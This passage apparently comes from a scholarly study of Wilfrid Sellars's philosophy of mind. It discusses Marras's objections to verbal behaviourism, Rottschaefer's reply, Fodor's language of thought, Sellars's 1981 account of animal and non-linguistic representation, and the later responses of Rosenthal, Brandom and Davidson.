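
In Rottschaefer's summary, verbal behaviourism requires speech to be conceptual "in an underivative sense", and Marras held that Sellars's own methodology rules this out. With the help of premises that Sellars seems to accept elsewhere, we can spell the argument out like this:

1. According to verbal behaviourism, speech is conceptual in its own right. When the woman at the window says "It will rain", her words are about rain, and they don't get this from anything else.
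2. By Sellars's method, a concept is theoretical if people use it to explain what they observe but can't define it in terms of what they observe.
3. People use semantic categories to explain behaviour.
4. They can't define these categories in terms of observable behaviour.
5. So semantic categories are theoretical.
6. So speech is conceptual only in a derivative sense, which contradicts step 1.

Sellars could hardly deny step 4, since he had insisted on it to Chisholm. Step 3 also looks right. The Ryleans explain why a woman took her umbrella by citing what she said beforehand, and the sounds alone wouldn't explain it. A visitor who knew no English would hear the same sounds and still not know why she took it.

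Step 2 uses Sellars's own reasoning about thoughts against him. If "she thought that it would rain" is theoretical because it explains behaviour without being shorthand for it, then "she said that it would rain" seems to be theoretical for the same reason.

The move from step 5 to step 6 is less secure. Sellars held that "theoretical" describes how people come to apply a concept, and a molecule has its mass in its own right even though "molecule" is a theoretical term. An utterance might likewise be about rain in its own right even if people needed a theory to find this out. To reach step 6, Marras needs the further premise that the theory posits something behind the utterance that makes it meaningful. "Measles" is a concept of this kind. A doctor can see a rash, but it is a measles rash only because of a virus she can't see. If "means" works the same way, words have their meaning because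 of something hidden, and thoughts are the obvious candidate. The Ryleans would then have needed the concept of thought to understand "means", as Chisholm had said.

Theoretical mentalism might survive if the theory posits something other than thoughts. Scientists sometimes model one theoretical entity on another. In 1900 the German physicist Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as if they were the molecules of a gas, although nobody had observed either. Jones could similarly model thoughts on meaningful speech even if meaning were already a theoretical notion. Verbal behaviourism would be in more trouble, because if something hidden gives words their meaning, that hidden thing is a better candidate for thinking than the words are.

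### Sellars's reply

Sellars's reply, printed directly after Marras's paper in the same issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, relies on functional classification. If Sellars is right that the Ryleans are only classifying words by function when they say what "und" means, they need not posit anything beyond the word and its function.

This suggests that step 2 overlooks a kind of concept. When a football referee calls a tackle a foul, he is applying a rule. He isn't positing a hidden cause, but nobody could define a foul by angles and speeds either, since the same movement may be legal in rugby. Tripodi quotes Sellars's remark that semantic vocabulary is "fraught with ought", and gives this as one reason why Sellars could not accept the demand that psychologists define every concept by publicly accessible behaviour. A full description of what Germans do with "und" would still leave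 out how they ought to use it. The concept of meaning can therefore be indefinable in terms of behaviour for a reason unrelated to hidden entities.

Sellars had been looking for something like this for decades. He first took behaviourism seriously as a young professor at the University of Iowa. In an autobiographical passage that Tripodi quotes, he recalls being tempted by the idea that theories of reinforcement could connect the behaviour of white rats with that of human beings. However, he "could see no way of cashing it out in the philosophy of mind", because he couldn't relate it to intentionality. He later made that connection through rules, since humans are not only trained, as rats are, but also criticised for misusing words.

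The reply seems good, but it makes step 3 harder to understand. Calling a tackle a foul doesn't explain why the other player fell, since the collision explains that. If "she said that it would rain" classifies the woman's utterance under a rule, why does it explain her taking the umbrella? Sellars can answer that the classification also tells us how she has been trained. Someone whose words function as "it will rain" does tends to go on to "so I'll need the umbrella", and then to take it. But then her tendencies explain the action, and they extend well beyond anything her neighbours have heard her say or seen her do. Marras could ask whether the neighbours observe these tendencies or posit them.

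### How closely is meaning tied to behaviour?

The philosopher Fred Wilson responded to Marras in 1975, and Marras replied in *Sellars' behaviourism* (1976). As the title suggests, the argument had by then become one about Sellars's relation to behaviourism in general.

Wilson cited several works by Gustav Bergmann, a philosopher of science through whom Sellars had come to know the psychologist Kenneth Spence's learning theory. One of these works is about dispositional properties, which suggest another way to resist Marras. Nobody can see that a dry lump of sugar is soluble, but "soluble" isn't a theoretical term in the way that "molecule" is. Calling the lump soluble means roughly that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and we can observe both events. If "her words mean that it will rain" could be explained in the same way, step 4 would be false. The Ryleans already have the conditional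 sentences that such a definition would need.

Sellars cannot take this route, though other behaviourists may be able to. One conditional is roughly enough for "soluble", but meaning would require a great many, and Chisholm's example of the man whose aunt is waiting at the station suggests that these would still need words such as "believes" and "looks for". Sellars would also have to accept logical behaviourism about meaning, which he had denied in his letters to Chisholm.

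Marras returned to the problem in 1977, in a paper on the behaviourist foundation of Sellars's semantics. He observed that Sellars was well known to have tied meaning closely to Rylean concepts of behaviour, but that it was far from clear how. Some readers, such as Chisholm, had taken the connection to be very tight, and others very loose. J. Young had denied that talk of behaviour could give anyone an adequate basis for understanding talk of meaning.

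Both readings are bad for Sellars. If the tie is tight, he needs definitions that he believed to be impossible. If it is loose, the Ryleans can't have worked their way from describing behaviour to saying what words mean, and Sellars has simply given them the semantic vocabulary. He is entitled to do that because it is his story, but a follower of Chisholm will suspect that he gave them the concept of thought along with it.

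Peter Olen, who has written about the varieties of behaviourism in Sellars, describes a position between the two. On this view, one domain of discourse may be causally reducible to events in the material world without being logically reducible to them, because it differs in meaning from talk about those events. Sounds, bodies and training would be enough to produce meaningful speech, but no statement about them would mean the same as "'rot' means red". Sellars probably believed this, but it doesn't explain how the Ryleans came to understand "means". Moving molecules produced the heat that people felt for thousands of years without bringing them any nearer to the concept of a molecule.

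Olen also thinks that Sellars took a gamble, because his theory of meaning succeeds or fails with behaviourism. That may be too strong. The bishop has the same function in chess whether a player learned the moves from a teacher or a book, and "and" would have the same function in English even if children were born with much of their grammar. Functional classification requires regular patterns in what people say and do, and people who can criticise departures from them. It doesn't obviously require Skinner's account of how the patterns arose. Sellars does have to assume that these patterns are public enough for the Ryleans to recognise, and Marras questioned that assumption.

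### Seeing what something is for

Sellars returned to the subject in *Behaviorism, Language and Meaning* (1980). In his defence, published three years later, Rottschaefer argued that semantic categories are first of all teleological, meaning that they sort things by what they are for, and that they can therefore be observational.

"Corkscrew" is an everyday example. Corkscrews come in many shapes. Some have levers, and others are just a spiral with a handle. They share a purpose, which explains their features. The spiral, for example, is there to grip the cork. So "corkscrew" helps to explain what we observe, and we can't define it by shape or material. According to step 2, it should be a theoretical term, yet anyone can see that there is a corkscrew in a kitchen drawer.

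Purposes can also be visible in what people do. A man at his front door pats his coat, then his trousers, then puts his bag down and feels along the bottom of it. His neighbour, watching from across the road, sees that he is looking for his keys. She doesn't seem to work out his purpose from a record of his hand movements, and ten minutes later she may not remember which pocket he tried first. Still, "he's looking for his keys" explains why he put the bag down, and no list of movements would define it, since he could equally have looked for them by emptying the bag onto the step.

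Whether the neighbour is observing this depends on what counts as observation. *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* identifies Sellars's master idea as explaining observation by the ability to make reports without inferring them from anything else. By that standard a great deal is observable, including what people say. When someone says "It will rain", an English speaker usually hears them say that it will rain, without first noticing a string of vowels and consonants and then interpreting it.

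Tripodi borrows a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell between reaching a judgment without inference and being justified without inference. Suppose any button on a remote control turns the television on. A teenager nearly always wants channel 1, so he learns to turn the television on by pressing 1. Soon he presses 1 out of habit, even when he wants channel 2 and has to press 2 afterwards. He no longer makes an inference when he presses 1, but he has no reason for pressing it, observational or otherwise, so a response can be quick and effortless without being an observation.

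The neighbour seems to do better than the teenager. If someone asks how she knows that the man was looking for his keys, she can say that she saw him do it. If they press her, she may mention the pockets and the locked door. These details could make her report look like an inference, but she may be defending her eyesight, as people do when they are challenged about the colour of an apple and mention things such as the light.

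This supports Rottschaefer. But the claim that semantic categories *can* be observational doesn't yet answer Marras, because Sellars thought almost anything can become observational with enough training, as thoughts did for Dick.

Bee dances are a closer comparison. People had watched them long before anyone knew what the dances were for. In the 1940s the Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch worked out that the angle of the dance from the vertical corresponds to the angle between the food and the sun, and that the bee waggles for longer when the food is further away. A trained observer can now see where a dancing bee is sending the others. The observer is applying a teleological category, which is also semantic or close to it. That category is now observational, but it began as a hypothesis. If the Ryleans' notion of meaning began in the same way, Marras is right about it.

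So Rottschaefer needs semantic categories to have been observational from the start. This is plausible for a person's native language. Children don't seem to use a theory about movements to arrive at "Daddy is looking for his keys", and there is no obvious reason why "Daddy says it's raining" should be different. Foreign words are harder because their meaning may have to be inferred. A traveller may guess that "und" means "with", then hear a German complain that the weather is "kalt und nass", and change her mind. But her inferences don't make meaning theoretical, since she may also infer from wet streets that it rained in the night, and rain isn't a theoretical entity.

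Donald Davidson's view of meaning would make even the native case look more theoretical. For him, a statement of the conditions under which a sentence is true gives the sentence's meaning, and that statement must be derivable from a theory of truth for the whole language. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, finds that the theory seems to dissolve when Davidson tries to explain how speakers understand their own sentences, and that what remains is a "formless theory of interpretation". If Gauker is right, Davidson gives little reason to think that Rylean children needed a theory before they could understand their parents.

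### What is "It will rain" for?

The neighbour can see what the man is doing because he is doing it for a purpose. This is awkward for a defence of verbal behaviourism, because thinking-out-loud, the speech that matters most to the verbal behaviourist, has no purpose. The woman who murmurs "It will rain" at her window has no aim for an observer to recognise.

A defender of Rottschaefer can reply that a thing may have a function without anyone using it for a purpose. Sneezing clears the nose, though people don't normally sneeze in order to clear it. Likewise, the words "it will rain" may keep their function in English even when someone says them idly. This fits Sellars's comparison of speech with clocks and the dances of bees.

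It is less clear how anyone observes such a job. A speaker can use "It will rain" to warn a walker, console a gardener or end a dull conversation. "Take a coat" would have warned the walker just as well, but it means something else. So the uses that a listener can observe on a given occasion don't tell her what the sentence means. Its job also includes what follows from it and what it excludes, and this depends on its place among thousands of other sentences that she isn't hearing at the time.

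In chess, whether a king is in check depends on the rules for every piece that might attack it and on the position of any piece that might be in the way. We can explain why a player moved her king when she had a better move elsewhere by saying that it was in check. Nobody could define check by the shape of the pieces or their distance from one another. Yet a decent player just sees that the king is in check, while a beginner has to go through the pieces one by one. Someone who has learned a language might hear what an utterance means in the same way, although its meaning depends on much that she isn't hearing. I know of no reason why she would have to posit anything hidden to do this.

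### Does purpose bring the mind back?

The sentence "The man on the doorstep is looking for his keys" passes Chisholm's test for intentionality, because the man can look for his keys even if he left them at the office. So if the neighbour sees what the man is doing, she sees something with the property Chisholm reserved for the mind.

The search is hard to describe without that property. Suppose we say that the man goes from pocket to pocket and stops when he has the keys in his hand. He would also stop if he noticed a light on indoors and decided to ring the bell, or if he took his penknife for the keys. "Noticed", "decided" and "took for" are the kind of words we were trying to avoid, so this description has the same problem as the one of the man with the aunt. Appealing to purpose therefore does not let us derive intentionality from mere movement.

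Sellars had no such hope. He had a weaker requirement, that the Ryleans could understand meaning without the concept of an inner episode. The man searches for his keys on the doorstep for about a minute, and the neighbour can watch all of it. A Rylean could describe this as a search and still have no idea that anything was happening inside the man. Purpose does bring back aboutness, but in this case it doesn't require the concept of an inner episode, which Jones had yet to invent.

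Other cases are less favourable. Suppose the man is a burglar who pats his pockets so that anyone watching will think he lives there. For that minute he moves exactly as the owner would. The neighbour reports that he is looking for his keys, and discovers her mistake when he takes out a crowbar. Observers make mistakes, so this alone doesn't show that purposes are unobservable. But her report was already false while he was patting his pockets, and something must have made it false. The verbal behaviourist will say it was the burglar's readiness to say "She'll think I live here", had he been in the mood to think out loud. But the neighbour could no more easily see that readiness than she could see a thought.

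## Symbols before words: the second objection, 1973 to 1983

Marras had another objection, which would apply even if the Ryleans could simply hear what their neighbours' words mean, as Rottschaefer thought. As Rottschaefer reports it, Marras argued that overt speech can't be the model for all thought, because thought is primarily symbolic and words are only one kind of symbol.

A man carrying a sofa up to a flat stops at the door, looks at it for a few seconds, then tips the sofa on its end and swings it round the frame. He seems to have worked out how it would fit. If he remembers anything of those seconds, it may be the sofa turning, and he might struggle to put that movement into words even afterwards. Jones would say that something like speech went on inside the man, which seems a poor description of this case.

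### Symbols, words and propositions

A symbol is anything that someone uses to stand for something else. A knot in a handkerchief can stand for an errand, though it belongs to no language and is neither true nor false. Something is linguistic if it belongs to a language, like the word "Chicago", which also isn't true or false by itself. Something is propositional if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. The sentence "Chicago is north-east of Urbana" is propositional, and so is a map of Illinois with a circle for Chicago above and to the right of the one for Urbana.

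The map is propositional without being linguistic, so an inner state might be too. If it were, the man at the door could have had a correct thought about the sofa without any inner sentence.

"Primarily symbolic" could mean that most thinking uses symbols other than words. Sellars might accept that, since a model can be useful even if it fits only some cases well. It could also mean that using symbols is the basic ability and speech is a special case of it. Jones would then be wrong to expect all thinking to have the features of speech. He could drop the features that don't apply to maps and turning sofas, as he dropped the hidden tongue, but Marras can ask whether anything of speech would remain.

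To answer this, Sellars needed an account of what wordless symbols have in common with sentences, which he didn't publish until 1981. By then Jerry Fodor had argued that nobody could learn to talk without having inner symbols first.

### Fodor on learning a first word

Fodor's argument, in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, concerns a child who is learning her first language:

1. To learn the word "dog", she has to find out what it applies to.
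2. She can do this only by forming hypotheses and testing them against what she hears.
3. Each hypothesis has the form "'dog' applies to a thing if and only if it is such-and-such", and she needs some medium in which to represent the such-and-such.
4. In the correct hypothesis, the such-and-such covers dogs and nothing else.
5. So she needs a medium that can already represent dogs.
6. This medium can't be a language she has learned, because she is still learning her first.
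7. So she has an unlearned inner medium that can express whatever her first language can.

Suppose a child hears "dog" as a terrier goes past, and guesses that the word applies to anything small and furry. Her father corrects her when she calls the cat a dog, so she tries another guess. The correct guess must be that the word applies only to dogs, and she couldn't have made it without some way of representing dogs.

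One might ask how she learned the inner medium. Fodor replied that she didn't, and compared the medium to a computer's machine code. A computer has to translate programs written in other languages, but it is built to run machine code directly. O'Shea points out in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation* that Sellars had coined "Mentalese", now the usual nickname for such a medium, in 1964.

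Fodor concludes much more than that infants have some inner symbols. If he is right, learning to talk never enables a child to think anything her inner medium couldn't already express, though words may help her remember it or put it more briefly. Critics often ask whether babies are born with the concept of a carburettor. Parthemore (2014), in *The Case for Protoconcepts*, calls Fodor "infamous" for this radical nativism and holds that concepts and language both need something more modest, which he calls protoconcepts.

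### Training instead of guessing

Sellars had faced a similar problem in the regress of rules, where a child would need one language to learn another. One solution is to suppose that she has a basic inner language she never had to learn. *The Destruction and Reconstitution of Experience*, an essay on Sellars's account of children's earliest concepts, describes this solution as anticipating Fodor's hypothesis and says that Sellars rejected it.

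Since Sellars held that parents can train a child to use a word before she can represent what it applies to, he would deny step 2 of Fodor's argument.

But training doesn't explain everything about how she learns. A father may smile when his daughter says "red" in front of a ball, but the ball is also round, shiny and her favourite toy, so she can't tell from his smile alone which of these features the word describes. Children soon apply such words correctly to new things, so something in them must favour some resemblances over others. Fodor would say that they are choosing between hypotheses. Sellars can deny that the child represents any alternatives, but he still has to explain what, besides training, leads her to favour the right resemblances.

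Fodor's account is incomplete too. If a child has an inner symbol that applies to dogs, something must make it apply to dogs rather than wolves, and Fodor can't explain this by saying that she learned it. He spent much of his later career on this problem. He also has to allow that a symbol can have a meaning without anyone ever having tested a hypothesis about it. If so, words might also get their meanings in some other way. Fodor could reply that words have to be learned, and that testing hypotheses was the only kind of learning anyone had described.

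That reply became weaker in the 1980s, when connectionism grew popular. Connectionists build networks of simple units and train them on examples by making many small adjustments to the links between units. Such a network can learn to sort new examples correctly without needing a hypothesis of the form Fodor described. This makes step 2 look less secure, though it doesn't show that children learn the same way. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, sees a forerunner of connectionism in Sellars's idea that training can gradually give a physical system the right pattern of inner connections.

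Even if Fodor was wrong about hypotheses, he was right that a child can't begin with nothing. Sellars came to agree, and by 1981 he thought humans have a primitive system of representation from birth. But he didn't think it was a language, or that it could already express everything a child would later learn to say.

### The rat and the missile

Sellars presented *Mental events* (1981) at a symposium in Detroit in April 1980. His story of Jones had concerned the order of knowing. He now proposed to explain what thinking is in the order of being, using a general theory of representational systems. Such a system is an organised set of states that stand for things and guide behaviour, with or without language.

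One of Sellars's examples is a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. When it sees a triangle, it goes into an inner state and then leaps. As Akagi (2009) explains in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, Sellars didn't think this was enough for the rat to represent the panel as a triangle. The state would also have to lead to other states, such as one that counts as a primitive way of representing the panel as three-sided. Sellars had applied a similar test to parrots and small children.

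If the rat's state has enough of these connections, Sellars thought we could say that it means "this is triangular". We would be classifying it by function, as we do when we say that "und" means and. The match is far from perfect, because rats can't learn geometry, but Sellars had always allowed for imperfect matches. Suppose Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both", and we used "or" only for "one or the other but not both". For some purposes we might still say that "oder" means or, and for others we might refuse to.

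Sellars conceived of an animal's states as parts of a map of its surroundings. A paper map, though, is what he called a "parasitical" representational system, because it depends on its readers. The theory would explain nothing if the animal's map also needed a reader inside the animal.

Similarity of structure can't replace a reader in settling what each symbol on a map stands for. Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, point out that, causal connections aside, there are indefinitely many ways to match up two sets of items. Even three dots and three towns can be paired in six ways, and the dots themselves don't determine which is right. Sellars held that the animal's behaviour settles this. A symbol in its inner map stands for an object because the symbol is "the focal point of a strategy for finding" that object.

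A guided missile, another of his examples, needs no reader. Brandhoff describes such a system as having a map of its surroundings and a second part that combines a goal with the relevant piece of the map to produce a movement. If the map shows the target to the left and the missile is set to reach it, the missile turns left. An animal works in much the same way, except that natural selection, its own past and sometimes a trainer, rather than engineers, have set it up to do so.

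Chisholm would have noticed the words "strategy" and "finding". A dog can have a strategy for finding a bone that somebody has already taken away, so the phrase passes his test for intentionality, and Sellars may seem to assume the aboutness he is trying to explain. Sellars wrote that we can speak of a strategy here "not too metaphorically", which suggests that he saw the difficulty. He could reply, citing only causes and their history, that the dog's inner states are connected as they are because such connections led it, or its ancestors, to bones in the past. But a dog that finds a bone usually also encounters its smell and freshly dug earth, so the history alone may not determine which of these its inner state stands for.

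### A sentence without a predicate

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that a rat could have anything as complicated as a proposition in its head. "The panel is triangular" has a subject that picks out a thing and a predicate that describes it, and nobody expects to find separate signs for the two in a rat. Sellars had an answer in Jumblese, a notation he had been discussing since 1962, in which a name's style or position replaces the predicate.

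Koons and Sachs illustrate it with the sentence "The red tomato is on top of the brown table". Suppose that bold type represents a thing as red, italics represent it as brown, and writing one name above another represents the first thing as being on top of the second. The whole sentence then becomes:

> **tomato**
>
> *table*

The Jumblese version contains no words for "red", "brown" or "on top of". The word "tomato" refers to the tomato by its spelling and characterises it as red by the thickness of its letters. If the tomato is green, the inscription is false. A writer could correct it by changing the type, but there would be no sign for redness to cross out.

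O'Shea's more complex example is a red triangle that is larger than a blue square. English and ordinary logical notation need a separate sign for each colour and shape, but in Jumblese the lettering of each object's name can show its colour and shape, so two letters side by side express the whole statement.

Sellars concluded that a proposition needs two functions, referring and characterising, but not a separate sign for each. English does have separate signs, but he considered this "superficial". An animal's representations might also perform both functions without separate signs. Perhaps which cells are active in a dog's brain determines what the dog is representing, and how they are active determines what properties it represents that thing as having. This is only an illustration, since Sellars left it to scientists to discover what the inner medium is.

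Jumblese gives Sellars a partial reply to Marras. By changing the notation of an English sentence, it shows how a state with none of the grammar of speech could still do two of the main things a sentence does.

But Jumblese makes some simple things hard to say. Suppose we want to write that the tomato isn't red. If we print the name in ordinary type, we only leave out its colour. If we print it in the style for green, we say more than that it isn't red. We could add a mark that means "not", but such a mark is neither a name nor a style of writing a name. "All", "some" and "if" raise similar problems. Sellars recognised that subjects and predicates are useful because they make such refinements possible.

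### Smoke and fire

He used this difference to distinguish two kinds of representational system. Those he called Aristotelian, after the founder of logic, have explicit counterparts of words such as "not", "all" and "if". Those he called Humean, after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who traced our expectations about causes and effects to habit, have only associations that serve a similar function.

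Suppose a dog and its owner both smell smoke. The dog goes from a state that means "smoke here" to one that means "fire nearby", and runs. The owner may do the same, but she can also reach the second state through a general belief that wherever there is smoke, there is a fire nearby. The dog has no such belief, only a tendency to go from one state to the other.

Sellars still called what the dog does a primitive form of inference. Not every regular sequence counts, since a kettle regularly boils after somebody switches it on but isn't inferring. Akagi explains that the dog's tendency is pattern-governed, because the dog's history and that of its ancestors have selected it. So we can say that something has gone wrong if the dog expects fire whenever it smells soap, even though it hasn't broken any rule it knows about.

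The difference matters in practice when the habit misleads. If stage smoke fills a theatre, the owner can tell herself that this smoke comes from a machine, make an exception and stay in her seat. Other people can also tell her that she is mistaken. The dog may come to ignore stage smoke after enough exposure to it, but Koons and Sachs say that only feedback from the environment, never discussion, corrects a Humean inference. Sellars writes that someone who has fully learned a language can "reason about entailments" as well as in accordance with them.

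This involves more than having a general statement somewhere in the system. In 1960 Sellars imagined a robot that records its observations on a tape. If the tape shows thunder after lightning several times and never lightning without thunder, the robot prints "whenever lightning, thunder". If an exception turns up, its wiring cancels the line. By the standard of 1981 the robot seems more than a Humean system, because its tape contains a counterpart of "whenever". But it doesn't consider whether the exception was a good reason to give up the generalisation. Akagi thinks the essential point is that rational systems represent their own transitions so that they can scrutinise them, and it is doubtful that the robot does that.

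### Was awareness a linguistic affair?

In 1956 Sellars wrote that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts, and even of particular things, "is a linguistic affair". In *Mental events* he wrote that the concept of "pre-linguistic awarenesses is perfectly intelligible", and explained that he meant innate abilities to be aware of something as something. Taken at face value, the two statements contradict each other, because a dog that is aware of smoke as smoke is aware of a particular thing and of its sort, but has no language.

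O'Shea suggests that Sellars was distinguishing two systems of norms, one for creatures that give reasons and one for organisms whose states have biological functions. Humans are subject to both. We could then read the 1956 claim as being about the more demanding kind of awareness, which a person can defend if someone challenges it.

Sellars was also already familiar with the idea of an animal with an inner map. Koons and Sachs trace it to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who concluded from maze experiments that rats find their way using an inner model of their surroundings. Tolman published his paper on "cognitive maps" in 1948, and Sellars referred to it the next year. Sellars had also been writing about the dances of bees since 1954.

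This shows that Sellars's philosophy had long had room for animal representation, but it doesn't remove the contradiction, because his 1956 sentence covers "all" awareness, not only awareness that one can defend. The simplest conclusion is that he narrowed the claim and could have said so more clearly.

Sellars didn't need to give up his attack on the Myth of the Given, because the rat can represent a triangle as a triangle only through the connections between its state and many others. Having a triangle in front of it isn't enough. Even with these connections, he didn't credit the rat with the kind of knowledge that people can justify.

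The narrower claim may also be false. In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson uses Sellars's own distinction to design a test. Nelson argues that an animal can solve some tasks by mapping its surroundings, while others require awareness of abstract relations. If an animal without language can do the second kind, then concepts don't require language, even on a fairly demanding view of what a concept is.

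### A model need not be an origin

In 1983, Rottschaefer accepted that thought is primarily symbolic but held that theoretical mentalism survives. One reason to agree is that a model doesn't have to be older than the thing it helps us understand. We understand the heart as a pump, although animals had hearts long before anyone built a pump. Inner symbols may likewise be older than words, even if people needed speech to form a concept of them. Even Fodor's theory is compatible with this. He believed that inner symbols make it possible to learn a language, but described them by comparing them with sentences.

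This reply isn't enough, because Marras carefully distinguished the order of knowing from the order of being. His objection was that speech doesn't fit all thought. Comparing the heart to a pump works only because hearts really do pump, so we need to ask how well speech fits a thought that doesn't use words.

It fits the man with the sofa better than one might expect. He was in a state that stood for the sofa and the door, and that represented the sofa as narrow enough to go through if he tipped it up. The state could have been wrong, and it led him to act. Jones borrowed these features from speech, and "it will fit if I stand it on end" seems a fair report of what the man was thinking.

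The report is only approximate, though. A sentence can say that Chicago is north-east of Urbana without giving the distance, but a map drawn to scale can't show the direction without also showing the distance. A map of ten towns fixes forty-five distances. The man's state may similarly have represented an exact angle and the curve of the sofa's arm, for which he has no words. Sellars was aware of the problem, and called the practice of reporting an inner state by quoting one of our own sentences "merely a useful dodge". If none of our sentences has the right function, we have to describe the function itself, by saying what causes the state and what it leads to.

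Jones, then, takes mainly a pattern of connections from speech, and he might have got it from something else. The Ryleans presumably draw maps, so he could have posited inner maps instead of inner sentences. Sellars could object that a map in a drawer isn't anybody's thinking, whereas a candid remark can be. But an architect who moves a wall on her drawing and then moves it back seems to be thinking on paper, just as other people think out loud. Her neighbours could explain what she built by what she drew, as they explain why someone carries an umbrella by his remark about rain.

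Jones would therefore do better to model thoughts on everything people do openly with symbols. Speech would still be the most important part of the model, since it is hard to express "not" or "if" in a drawing. This is still theoretical mentalism in most respects, because thoughts remain real inner episodes that people posit to explain behaviour and understand on the model of public behaviour. With this amendment, Rottschaefer's claim seems right.

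Verbal behaviourism is harder to amend. The man at the door wasn't about to say anything precise enough to explain how he turned the sofa. If he was thinking, thinking can't always be saying something or being about to say it. A verbal behaviourist could refuse to call it thinking, but would still have to explain how the man got the sofa through the door.

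## What later philosophers kept and dropped, 1975 to 2026

Verbal behaviourism and theoretical mentalism each combine several claims, and later philosophers mostly accepted some and rejected others. They disagree about whether the meaning of speech depends on inner thoughts and whether a creature without language can think.

### Keeping Jones's posit

Rosenthal keeps most of theoretical mentalism, including the claim that we understand each thought through the words that would express it.

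Rosenthal argues for this by asking where the concept of a thought comes from. When the woman with the umbrella notices that she is thinking about rain, she is aware of her thought as a thought, so she must already have the concept. Many philosophers would say that she got it by attending to her own conscious thoughts. Rosenthal objects that nobody has explained how consciousness could supply a concept, and that calling the concept innate doesn't explain where it comes from either. Jones's theory does explain this, because the Ryleans model the concept on what people say, which they can already describe.

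Triplett couldn't believe that people would have thoughts for generations without noticing them. Rosenthal points out that the answer to a problem sometimes comes to us suddenly, so we must have been thinking about it without being aware of it. Since some thoughts are unconscious, he says, all of them could have been. Inferring "all" from "some" can fail. Some banknotes are forged, for example, but they couldn't all be, because a forged note depends on there being real ones to imitate. An unconscious thought, though, doesn't seem to depend on conscious ones in that way.

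Rosenthal also improves on Sellars's account of how Dick learns to report his thoughts. People can appropriately say "I think it's raining" on nearly all the occasions when they can appropriately say "It's raining". Once they have the concept of a thought, they get used to exchanging one sentence for the other without having to observe themselves. If so, Dick doesn't need separate training for each thought, though Tripodi had feared he would.

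### Lies and small differences

Rosenthal answers two objections. One is based on the British philosopher Paul Grice, who explained a speaker's meaning in terms of her intentions. Roughly, a woman who says "It's raining" means that it is raining because she intends her listener to believe it. If Grice was right, the Ryleans couldn't understand what speakers mean without a concept of intention, so they would need part of Jones's theory before Jones proposed it.

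Rosenthal replies that Grice's account can't distinguish lies from honest speech. A man who falsely tells his wife that it is dry outside intends her to believe it, just as an honest man would, so Grice has to say that the two men mean the same thing. Rosenthal thinks the liar means nothing by his words, because he doesn't think it is dry and only pretends to, like an actor.

This reply is odd, because most people would say that the liar did mean that it was dry, and that this is what made his remark a lie. It also raises a problem for the story of Jones. If a speaker means something only when he has the matching thought, the Ryleans need a way to recognise sincere speech without the concept of a thought. They could check whether a remark fits with the rest of what the speaker does. A man who says it is dry and then takes his umbrella is probably lying, but a careful liar would leave his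 umbrella at home, and the Ryleans would wrongly think him sincere. They could still understand most honest speech, which may be all that Jones needs.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raise the other objection. Rosenthal agrees with Sellars that the content of a thought depends on its role among a person's other thoughts. But no two people have exactly the same set of thoughts. It seems to follow that no two people ever think the same thing, and that the woman's thought about rain changes whenever she learns anything.

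Rosenthal accepts that such differences exist but says most are too small to matter. We call two coats the same colour without expecting a perfect match, and he sees no reason to demand more of thoughts. This seems right for two neighbours who expect rain. It is less helpful when one of them thinks spirits send the rain, because then we need to know which connections count most, and we can't work that out from the comparison with colours.

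On the same theory, Rosenthal can credit infants and animals with thoughts, because some of their behaviour is purposive enough to require inner states with the right functions. But he expects none of their thoughts to be conscious, because they have no concept of a thought, although their pains and other sensations can be conscious.

### Commitments instead of episodes

The American philosopher Richard Rorty divided Sellars's admirers into a right wing, impressed by his claim that science is the measure of what exists, and a left wing, impressed by his claim that to call something knowledge is to place it among reasons. Brandom (2026), in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, recalls Rorty's hope that the two wings would get on better than the right-wing and left-wing followers of Hegel did. Rosenthal suspects that a very complicated description of people's dispositions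 could in principle replace talk of how they ought to use words. Brandom, who belongs to the left wing, holds that meaning is a matter of norms that no such description captures.

His main argument starts from the difference between responding to something and describing it. *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* points out that iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others. In a sense it sorts them into two kinds, but nobody thinks it has a concept of damp. Responding more reliably wouldn't give it one. Suppose a new warehouse worker learns to put red stickers on exactly the right boxes. He may still not know whether a sticker means that a box is fragile, dangerous or already sold. For him the sticker is what Brandom, following Sellars, calls a label. It becomes a description when he knows what follows from it, for example that nobody should stack anything on the box.

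On this view, to make a claim is to take on a commitment. A woman who says "It will rain" commits herself to whatever follows, such as that the washing will get wet, and she owes a reason if someone challenges her. Her words get their meaning from their place in this practice of giving and asking for reasons, so inner thoughts aren't needed to explain it. In Brandom's account of Sellars, to grasp a concept is to master the use of a word. A dog can feel and respond, but it has no words, so it has no concepts and doesn't think in this sense.

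The example of the stickers suggests only that concepts require inferences, and Sellars's dog went from "smoke here" to "fire nearby" without any words. To exclude the dog, Brandom has to add a separate claim, that an inference is real only if others can hold the thinker responsible for it. Someone who thinks of inference as a move from one inner state to another has little reason to accept that claim.

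Brandom also agrees with Sellars that we use words for what people believe and mean to make explicit something about the practice of describing things, rather than to describe the world. This view is hard to reconcile with Jones, who posits thoughts as causes, and it leaves the silent woman's case mostly unexplained. People can have a commitment for years, as after making a promise, and can be committed to consequences that have never occurred to them, so a list of her commitments wouldn't tell us what went through her mind at ten past eight.

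### Davidson on being mistaken

Donald Davidson denied that either speech or thought could fully explain the other. He argued for this in *Thought and talk* (1975), which he included in a 1984 collection and which later appeared in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013). Like Chisholm, he thought that speaking depends on thinking. For example, to say in English that a candle has gone out, a speaker has to intend his words to be true only if the candle has gone out. But Davidson also thought that nobody can have thoughts without being able to interpret what someone else says.

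Davidson was not persuaded by an easier argument, close to verbal behaviourism, that only speakers can have beliefs. It takes "Jones believes that snow is white" to mean that Jones would be speaking honestly if he said so, which makes believing a disposition to speak. The sentence describes a state that an honest speaker would be in, but it doesn't rule out that a creature without language could be in that state too.

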